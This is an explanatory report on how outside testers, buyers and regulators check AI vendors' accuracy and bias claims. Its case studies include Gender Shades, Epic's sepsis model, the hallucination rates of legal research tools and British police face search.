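# Outside testing of AI vendors' claims, compared with mandated standards and audits

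## What do AI vendors claim, and who checks it?

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) software that recognises faces, ranks job applicants, reads medical scans, scores borrowers and guesses whether a machine wrote an essay. Buyers can seldom tell from a demonstration how often such a product errs, or on whom, so they rely on what the seller says. Some of what sellers say, such as that a product is "responsible" or "cutting-edge", is too vague to check. A vendor claim here means a statement about what a product does that someone could show to be wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can help show to be true or false.

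There are two broad ways to keep such claims honest. People outside the company can test the product and publish the results, or a government can set standards and require audits.

### Four kinds of claim

The plainest vendor claims are numerical. Workado, which sells a tool for spotting AI-written text, claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs like ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. To prove such a claim, a vendor needs to count the tool's errors on a sample of texts of known authorship, in the same mix that customers will submit. The mix matters because a tool can be accurate on one type of text and not on others. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, alleged that Workado had tuned its model to classify only academic writing. If so, a good score on student essays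 would be weak evidence of its accuracy on blog posts.

A comparative claim ranks a product against others. IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, claimed one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. Proving that requires testing rivals' products too, on the same images and under the same rules, and the proof is out of date once a competitor releases something better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs such a comparison for face recognition. An FTC commissioner noted that IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best algorithms in it (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

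IntelliVision also promised "zero gender or racial bias". People disagree about what fairness claims like this one mean, a problem that rarely arises with accuracy claims. "Bias" could refer to unequal error rates across groups, but Ferguson listed other considerations, including the developers' intentions, their diligence in avoiding artificial disparities, and whether a disparity reflects some underlying reality. He declined to choose between them and said the seller must be able to support every meaning that a reasonable customer could take from an undefined word. To support a claim of equal error rates, the seller must count the errors in each group and test enough people in each for a meaningful comparison. Even then, a finite test can show only that the difference is small, so it cannot prove "zero" bias.

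Process claims concern how the vendor made the product. IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. A tester who can only submit pictures and read the answers can do little to check such a claim. Poor results for some group might raise suspicion, but proof requires the vendor's training data and records of where the data came from.

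### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a vendor tests an AI-text detector on 1,000 essays, 900 from students in group A and 100 from students in group B. These numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays that students wrote themselves | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged as AI | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Essays that AI wrote | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Of these, missed by the tool | 10 | 1 | 11 |
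| Accuracy | 97.3% | 75.0% | 95.1% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 30.0% | 4.9% |
| False negative rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right, here 951 out of 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, here 38 of the 780 essays that students wrote themselves. The false negative rate is the share of positive cases that it misses, here 11 of the 220 essays that AI wrote.

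The vendor can truthfully advertise "95 percent accurate", even though an honest student in group B runs a 30 percent risk of a false accusation, fifteen times the risk in group A. This barely affects the overall figure because group B supplies only a tenth of the essays. With equal numbers from each group and the same error rates, accuracy would drop to about 86 percent. Students wrote 24 of the 43 group B essays that the tool flags, so more than half of those accusations are false.

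The table also shows that the tool misses AI-written work equally often in both groups, and a vendor could publish that comparison alone as evidence of no bias. A program that never flagged anything would be 78 percent accurate on these essays, so a vendor's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the thing being detected was in the test.

### Who does the testing

Most testing begins inside the company, which has the model, the data and the engineers who understand both. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, rated internal evaluation as more mature than independent evaluation. It also warned that firms may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would and often keep the results private.

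In a commissioned audit, the vendor chooses and pays an outside firm. The auditor may see material that outsiders would not, but the vendor can shape the audit's scope and sometimes its publication. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the conflicting accounts of an audit that the hiring-software company HireVue bought from a consultancy as an example of what can happen when the company controls how the findings are released.

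A buyer can also order a test, typically as a condition of the contract. A city shopping for facial recognition, for example, might demand evidence about bias before it signs. The buyer has an interest in whether the product works and more leverage than a researcher, but its interests may not match those of the people it will use the product on. Raji and colleagues make this point about policing tools, whose developers attend more to the police than to the neighbourhoods where the police use the tools.

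Outside tests come from people the vendor does not employ, pay or direct, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups, rival firms and ordinary users. They choose what to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about the safety of the most advanced AI models, but it describes a trade-off that applies just as well to accuracy claims. A company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access that a proper assessment needs.

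The terms for AI auditors are inconsistent, which makes vendors' claims of outside testing hard to interpret. If a vendor hires a consultancy to examine its product, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) would class the consultancy as an internal auditor because it has a contract with the vendor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would class it as an external auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call its work a second-party audit, a term that Raji and colleagues use for audits on behalf of a contractual counterparty such as a customer. Some people would call the consultancy a third party. A press release announcing a "third-party audit" therefore leaves open who chose the auditor and who paid, though *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that the company usually paid. Published research is often no clearer.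 *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes, found that over half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor.

### Three ways to test a claim

A labelled benchmark is a set of cases, each labelled with the right answer. The tester runs the product on every case, compares its output with the labels and counts the errors, as in the table above. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in 2018 with commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found the systems significantly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. The method suits absolute and comparative claims, and also fairness claims if the labels record each person's group. The results are reliable only if the labels are right and the cases resemble those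 the product will handle in use.

Testing with paired inputs began before algorithms, in studies of housing discrimination. Researchers sent landlords two applicants who were alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, and recorded how each fared over many visits. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces the move from these studies to the testing of algorithms. Mökander reports that in 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to bring a callback. Software makes the method easy to repeat, since a tester can submit the same résumé a thousand times and change only the name. The tester can see whether the name made a difference without knowing which applicant deserved the job. But because the test doesn't compare results with correct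 answers, it doesn't measure accuracy, and a hiring tool that scored everyone at random would pass.

In the remaining design, the tester compares past predictions with records of what happened. For example, if a lender's software predicted three years ago which borrowers would default, the accounts now show who did. Unlike benchmarks or invented résumés, these cases come from actual use. But the tester needs both the old predictions and the outcomes, which a customer or a public agency usually holds. The record may also be a poor measure of the event, as an arrest is of a crime. Acting on a prediction can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was wrong, since a bank that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid.

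Outsiders have used such methods on many products. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of algorithms in public use, 21 of them mainly about discrimination. Some testers queried a system directly, some wrote programs that posed as users, and some paid real users to take part. Bandy found few audits of the code itself, which is one reason process claims often go unchecked.

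### From a fault to a consequence

Accountability here means that someone finds a fault, the vendor must answer for it, and a consequence follows. Finding a fault does not by itself oblige anyone to fix it. The idea comes from the study of government. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union, describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body to whom the actor owes an explanation. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, the forum questions the actor and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

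Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. Bovens did not require formal penalties, and counted a ruined public image as a consequence. The body that passes judgement also need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and recommend a remedy, but relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Outside testers of AI are in roughly the ombudsman's position, except that they hold no public office and vendors have no general duty to reply to them.

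Kun is stricter about penalties, arguing that there is no accountability without a sanction, and adds a final step in which the developer updates the product. That addition seems right for AI, where the aim is for the next version to make fewer errors. The sequence often stops early. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some audits led to the outcomes the auditors wanted.

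### What a rule adds

A mandated standard can supply some of the missing steps by turning a vendor's promise, or the public's expectation, into a legal requirement. A design standard prescribes how a company must build or manage its product. For instance, it might require a minimum number of training images from every ethnic group. A performance standard sets a result, such as a false positive rate of no more than 1 percent in any group, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. In practice the two types overlap, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, treats them as ends of a spectrum. Some rules require a firm to evaluate its own risks and plan how to manage them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) calls this approach management-based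 regulation. Such rules are closer to design standards, since a firm can comply with them whatever its product's error rate.

Both types are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare it to a Swiss army knife and argue that no single prescription fits every use and that regulators would struggle to monitor performance across all of them. It is much easier to write a standard for a tool that does one job, such as classifying tumours.

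Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. OMB's definition includes laboratory testing, inspection and certification, but also a supplier's own declaration, so the procedure may be less strict than it sounds. A mandated audit is an examination that the law requires a company to undergo. If the law lets the company choose and pay the auditor, the audit is also a commissioned one, with the same conflict of interest. A government could go further and require vendors to prove their claims through certification before release. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) favours putting the burden of proof on developers but calls certification of every AI system impractical. It also reports a concern that compulsory licensing would protect established firms from newcomers.

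Outsiders can test any product they can get hold of without waiting for legislation, and can look for faults that rule-makers did not anticipate, but they cannot force a vendor to open its training records, respond to their findings or compensate anyone. A regulator with the right powers can. To enforce a standard, however, it must first decide what counts as good enough, and people still disagree about that for claims like "no bias".

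## Do vendors change when outsiders publish a test?

The value of outside testing depends largely on how vendors respond to published bad results, which is hard to establish. Companies update AI products all the time and seldom explain why, so a product that improves after a critical test might have improved anyway. To tell whether the test prompted the change, someone has to measure the product before and after publication, and preferably do the same for a similar product that nobody criticised.

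Researchers came fairly close to answering this question for software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The evidence is thinner for a hospital tool that predicts sepsis and for AI legal research assistants, but those vendors had made more specific promises. All three cases began before 2025.

### The Gender Shades test

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined three gender classifiers that programmers could rent over the internet and build into their own products. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii each sold one, and Megvii's was called Face++. The companies had made few claims that a test could refute. None of their documentation gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The companies' implied claim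 was that the products worked well enough to sell, on whatever faces a customer might have.

Existing benchmarks were a poor test of that because they contained few dark-skinned people. In one, Adience, 86.2 percent of the subjects had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist classified each face by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They ran the portraits through each service in April and May 2017.

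Overall, the services identified gender correctly between 87.9 and 93.7 percent of the time, which was good enough for a company to advertise. But they got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in 20.8 percent of cases (Microsoft), 34.5 percent (Face++) and 34.7 percent (IBM), compared with 50 percent for random guessing. For lighter-skinned men, no service was wrong more than 0.8 percent of the time.

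Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern among the South African members alone, whom they examined separately in case the European portraits were better photographs. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, and the group included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training photographs.

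They told the three companies privately before telling the public, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. The companies received the paper on 19 December 2017, with their names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and the authors presented them at a conference two weeks later.

The news site Quartz reported the companies' replies that month. IBM said it had a new version with different training data, and reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on a set of face images modelled on the researchers' set. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii did not reply. IBM released its new version 66 days after the December notice, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs a day apart in late June. Microsoft said it had cut errors on darker-skinned men and women "by up to 20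 times" after expanding its training and benchmark data, collecting more images with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improving the classifier.

Companies often announce improvements, but outsiders rarely get to check them on the original test. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports one such check. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions, and through systems from Amazon and a small company called Kairos, neither of which the original paper had named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows.

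| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Spring 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

In its abstract, *Actionable Auditing* reports this as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error". These are percentage points. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points, or about half, and Microsoft's fell by more than nine tenths. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's mistakes on them fell from about 56 to about 4. The abstract also says that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the December notice. The versions first tested predated that notice, and about 15 months separated the two sets of measurements.

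In the retest, Raji and Buolamwini also measured an error of 17.0 percent for IBM's software, whereas IBM had reported about 3.5 percent. The figures differed mainly because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, while the researchers took whichever gender the software rated as more likely. IBM's figure was accurate for a customer who discarded the less certain answers. Megvii improved the most, although it had not replied to the researchers, and IBM improved the least despite sending the fullest reply.

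### Did naming the companies cause the change?

In a natural experiment, events rather than a researcher determine which of a set of similar subjects receive a treatment. Here the treatment was public criticism by name. Of the three companies named, two had much lower error rates a year later, and IBM improved more modestly. Amazon and Kairos were not named, and their error rates in 2018 looked like those of the named companies in 2017. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace for other reasons, Amazon and Kairos should have had lower error rates by then.

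However, nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can compare the two groups' final error rates but not how much they improved. Amazon's error might have fallen to 31 percent from, say, 45, in which case it improved about as much as some of the named companies.

The groups also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru chose large or prominent vendors with public demonstrations of their software. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly taken up the subject after *Gender Shades* appeared. Kairos complicates any simple theory of public pressure because it knew about the problem, said it cared, and still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. It may have needed more time, but five companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

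In its reply to the researchers in February 2018, IBM said it had been working on the new version for nine months. If so, the work started around May 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru were still running their tests and long before they told IBM the results, so the paper cannot have caused it. But IBM had a reason to say this, since a company looks better if it found a problem itself. Even if the claim is true, the coming publication may have changed what IBM worked on or how quickly it finished.

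Microsoft's case is easier to connect to the test. In its June announcement, Microsoft said the update addressed recent concerns about gender classification across skin tones, and it linked to the Gender Shades project. Publication probably led Microsoft to give the problem higher priority, even if some improvement would have come anyway. Later researchers often make a stronger claim. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI, cites the episode as showing that public tests with results for each group can prompt meaningful changes. Raji and Buolamwini's data are consistent with that claim but do not prove it.

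### Amazon's reply

Amazon disputed the result. According to a January 2019 VentureBeat report, the company said it had tested an updated version of its Rekognition software and found no difference in gender accuracy across ethnicities. It complained that the researchers had not made clear what confidence threshold they used. It also said that guessing someone's gender is a different function from matching a face to a name, so the accuracy of one doesn't indicate the accuracy of the other. An Amazon executive said the company had found no false matches in its own test of face matching, which used a 99 percent threshold.

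Amazon was right that classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks. But that meant its matching results did not answer a finding about gender, and they did not show that matching was free of the same problem. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms later in 2019, it found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Amazon's argument about versions was stronger, because it had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the August retest. When the paper came out, it described a version that customers were no longer getting.

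Outside testers benefit from having allies whom the vendor's engineers respect. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that 26 researchers signed a rebuttal of Amazon's response and called on the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division and Yoshua Bengio, who had recently won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

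### Do vendors fix only what outsiders test?

A company that wants to avoid further criticism needs to improve only what it expects people to measure. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of this. They assembled photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. In October 2019 they used the photographs to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which had not been publicly tested before, and compared the results for the best-served and worst-served of the four groups.

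The gap on gender, the task that had brought Microsoft and Amazon bad publicity, was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. The gap on guessing people's ages to within eight years, a task that had attracted no such attention, was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon. Darker-skinned women had the worst results in both. Microsoft had said in 2018 that its new data collection took account of age as well as skin tone and gender, but that had not closed the gap in age estimates.

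The gender result supports the view that testing works, because after Amazon was named, its result resembled those of the other named companies. The age result is less clear, because nobody had measured the age gap earlier and it may have been shrinking too. Age is also harder to guess than gender, and Clarifai, with a smaller gap of 11.21 points, was right only 55 percent of the time. Some age labels may also be wrong, because the researchers calculated each celebrity's age from the photograph's upload date. An old picture uploaded late would make a correct guess look wrong, and with 20 people in a group, a few such pictures could affect the result. Still, a 29-point gap is large, and the finding is what one would expect if companies focus on the problems critics examine.

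A later test raised doubts about whether high accuracy on one set of faces carries over to others. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five systems identified the gender of professional cricketers in photographs from a sports website. On women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, Microsoft's system was right 88.4 percent of the time, Amazon's 82.1 percent and Face++ 61.3 percent. All three were right on at least 98.8 percent of the men from the same places. They also scored above 99 percent on the celebrity photographs from *Saving Face*, so the older benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

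The earlier improvement could still be real despite the results on cricketers. The classifiers were also less accurate on women than on men from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa, though the gap was smaller. On a separate set of photographs of Indian volunteers, Microsoft's classifier made no errors and Amazon's was 98.6 percent accurate. So something about the cricket photographs, besides where the women came from, made them difficult. A gender classifier that does well on portraits and badly on pictures from a sports site has improved, but by less than its benchmark scores suggest.

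The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini leads, reports in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software. It also reports that, after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the big companies made commitments of varying strength to stop selling face recognition to police. The League does not claim sole credit for these changes, and that year's protests were plainly a large part of the reason. In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that guesses gender, age or emotional state, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft said the software did not work equally well across uses, regions and groups, and that people could misuse it to stereotype or discriminate.

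*Saving Face* had similarly argued that gender classification can harm people even when it is accurate, because it excludes those who are transgender or non-binary, and that reducing its error rate might be the wrong goal. The Algorithmic Justice League stopped supplying the parliamentary portraits used in the original test because European data protection law now covers many of them, so outsiders can no longer rerun the test.

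### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills many hospital patients, and early treatment with fluids and antibiotics saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, added a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test that compared the model's scores with what had happened to patients at their hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological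 Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review of this research, reports that the model flagged 33 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, and that 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse responding to the alerts would check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before relying on it, including by choosing a suitable threshold for alerts. This is a reasonable reply to some of the results, because with a lower threshold the model would have caught more than 33 percent of cases, though with more false alarms. But the AUC takes in every possible threshold, so no choice of threshold could have raised it from 0.63. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients might have raised it, but if the model needed retraining to match the figures that Epic gave to buyers,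 those figures did not describe the model as it arrived.

Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest is slightly worse than chance, and the highest matches the best figure Epic had given. Epic's numbers could therefore be accurate for one hospital and badly misleading for another, and a buyer could not tell which it was without running a test. Yet the multicentre study of the second version, discussed next, notes that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients.

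Epic has since developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and finds AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That looks like an improvement, since the lowest of these AUCs is about equal to the best result for the old version. The results for the two versions come from different studies, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The newer study also found that performance varied considerably between institutions, that few of the flagged patients had sepsis, and that staff received a large number of alerts.

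A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms when a condition is uncommon. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. Its AUC would be around 0.9, but 95 of the 135 patients it flags, or 70 percent, would not have sepsis. The multicentre study therefore advises hospitals to test the model locally, plan for false positives, and find ways to silence repeated alerts.

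The Michigan test plausibly led to the new version, but the evidence for this link is the order of events. The test came first, and it gave Epic's customers a reason to ask questions. No rival sepsis model escaped criticism and could serve as a comparison, as Amazon and Kairos did, to show what would have happened without the test. Epic would also have had ordinary commercial reasons to update a model of that age.

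The testers had an advantage over Buolamwini and Gebru because they worked at a hospital that used the product. They had both its predictions and the patients' outcomes, and their colleagues at other hospitals were Epic's customers. Their work mattered because regulators often do not require such testing. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* which found that the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration does not oversee many of them.

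### Legal research tools

Language models sometimes make up court cases, and lawyers who cite these cases in filings get into trouble. Companies that sell legal research software offered a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a library of real legal documents and the language model writes its answer from the results. Some vendors advertised tools built this way as free from hallucination, the usual term for false output from a language model.

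In May 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University published a test of AI legal research tools from the two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Steven Lerner described the results and the ensuing dispute in Law360 Pulse, a trade publication that LexisNexis owns. Each company's tool hallucinated more than 17 percent of the time. LexisNexis's tool answered accurately 65 percent of the time, about three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's tool.

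The Thomson Reuters tool was far less accurate than the other tool but seems to have hallucinated about as often. This is possible because a tool can also fail by refusing to answer or giving only part of an answer. If the Thomson Reuters tool was accurate a little over 20 percent of the time and hallucinated in roughly 17 percent of cases, then it refused or answered only in part in about 60 percent. A vendor could therefore lower its tool's hallucination rate, even to zero, by making the tool decline more questions.

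The vendors' promises were also open to interpretation. Retrieval makes a program less likely to cite a case that does not exist, but the program can still cite a real case for something the court never held. The Stanford team counted both as hallucinations. A vendor that had promised only real citations could say that the team had tested it against a broader promise, although a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably have expected the broader one.

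Thomson Reuters objected instead that the researchers had tested the wrong product, a tool called Ask Practical Law AI, when they should have tested the AI research assistant in Westlaw, its main legal database. The researchers answered that they had asked for access to that product and the company had refused. They then gained access and released a revised study a week after the first version. The Westlaw tool gave false information 33 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis said that nobody had contacted it before publication and that its own research showed a lower rate of hallucination.

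So the first visible change after publication was to the study rather than to the products. A law firm's head of knowledge services told Lerner that he supported independent testing, but that this study might have damaged lawyers' trust in the academics who do it. Choosing a better product to test first would have avoided much of the dispute, as would earlier cooperation from Thomson Reuters.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, concluded that legal technology needs a public benchmark that vendors agree to run. He said that academics should not have to check vendors' claims at great expense, and that companies that say their systems do not hallucinate should produce the evidence. He also suggested that law firms use their buying power to demand it. Soon after the study came out, four law librarians from Harvard, Ohio State and the University of Oklahoma proposed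 a set of research tasks for testing such tools. In February 2026 Tobey and colleagues, who are lawyers, still named law as a field with serious problems in evaluating AI products.

The language models behind these tools have improved greatly since 2024, so the figures of 17 and 33 percent are a poor guide to what a lawyer would get today. They also don't show whether the criticism made a difference. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions to successive versions of the tools, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their portraits, and then separate the effect of publicity from that of better models, which the legal publishers would have gotten anyway.

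### How often tests lead to change

These cases are well known partly because they had consequences, so they are a poor guide to the average test. In their review of AI audits, Birhane and colleagues call concrete effects, such as product recalls, redesigns and changes in company policy, "fairly uncommon". The effect of academic work was often unclear. Audits by journalists had led to regulatory action, lawsuits and reforms, and audits by campaign groups had led to successful lawsuits and moratoriums. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, used investigations and legal challenges to help overturn an algorithm for awarding school exam grades and to stop the Home Office from using another to sort visa applications.

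Academics have less effect partly because many do not ask for change. Of the papers that tested a particular product, model or algorithm, about a third mentioned bias in the abstract and only 14 percent mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues found that academics rarely demanded change when they presented their findings, and that many prominent papers had co-authors from large technology companies who were studying their own employers' systems. In the academic audits with the most visible results, researchers publicly named a company, and the press, activists or regulators then took up the findings.

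The review's findings fit the story of *Gender Shades* but are not entirely independent support for it, because the review uses *Gender Shades* and its sequel as a leading example of an audit that worked, and Deborah Raji co-wrote both the review and the sequel. The reviewers also defined impact broadly, counting even press coverage of a neglected harm. They relied on audit reports and news stories to find it, so they would have missed companies that fixed faults quietly and may have credited audits with changes that had other causes. Effects can also take years to appear. These problems make a reliable success rate unlikely, but a reader who had heard only of the famous cases would overestimate how often audits work.

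### What made change more likely

In each of the three cases, the testers named the vendor, which embarrassed it and also added competitive pressure. A finding that "commercial gender classifiers" are inaccurate gives no single company a reason to act, but a table comparing Microsoft, IBM and Face++ gives each a reason to worry about the other two, because if one improves, the others look worse.

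It also helped when others could repeat the test. Buolamwini and Gebru described their benchmark well enough for IBM to build a similar one within weeks, and Raji and Buolamwini could use the original to check the fixes the companies claimed. Hospitals could repeat the sepsis test on their own records. In the legal case, the vendors disputed which product counted and how often it failed. Those disputes were hard to settle without an agreed set of questions.

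Vendors' responses also depended on who read the results. Hospitals and law firms pay for these products and can challenge the vendor when a contract comes up for renewal. People misclassified by a gender classifier usually have no contract with its maker, so the pressure had to come through newspapers, politicians and the companies' own researchers. A test of a product sold to landlords or a few police forces may reveal an equally serious fault but not reach anyone whose opinion matters to the vendor.

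Finally, the vendors had a practical and affordable way to reduce the fault. Microsoft called improving its gender classifier mainly a technical challenge, to be met with more varied training data and careful measurement. Hallucination has been harder to remove, and legal publishers have no comparably simple fix. When a fix is expensive or unknown, a vendor can still respond more cheaply by disputing the test or toning down its advertising. It can also withdraw the product, as Microsoft eventually did with gender classification. For people who thought no company should sell the feature at all, that was better than a lower error rate.

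## How do users and competitors test claims?

Academics and journalists usually don't stand to gain or lose money from the products they test. Buyers, rival vendors, and the people a product is used on have more at stake. Each of these groups can find faults that academics would miss, but each also has reasons to overlook or tolerate some faults.

### Buyers

A buyer can test a product on the cases the product will handle. Before signing a contract, it can run several vendors' products on the same cases while the vendors are competing for its business. Afterwards, it can compare the product's output with what happened, as the Michigan hospital did with Epic's sepsis model. A hospital has a reason to care about false alarms because its own nurses must answer them. When somebody else bears the consequences of an error, a buyer may measure the error carefully and then accept it, as British police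 did with their national face search.

### The Police National Database

British police who have a picture of a suspect but no name, perhaps from a doorbell camera, can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to a *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software, published by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office bought the search algorithm from Cognitec, and in winter 2023 it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory was independent of Cognitec, but its client was the ministry that supplied the system to the police.

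The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's picture was in the database, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer's picture was missing, so anyone the software suggested was the wrong person.

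The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police can set it to return only matches above a threshold. As with Epic's sepsis alerts, a lower threshold produces more true matches but also more false ones. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
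|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. Nearly all the false positives among Black subjects involved women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4 percent. The estimate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but even a much lower rate would be far above the 0.1 percent for white women.

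Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but also some true matches. The software then found 98 percent of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91 percent of the white subjects and 87 percent of the Black subjects. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise because, compared with 0.80, it removed more than nine tenths of the false positives and lost less than two percentage points of true matches.

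A false match harms the person whom the software wrongly suggests from the database, who may be unknown to the searcher. The laboratory estimated the sex and ethnicity of these people, assuming that the suspects in the searches had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1 percent of the arrests it counted but an estimated 9 percent of the wrong top suggestions at a threshold of 0.70. The real disparity may be smaller, because the test database held as many Black women as white men, which the real one presumably does not.

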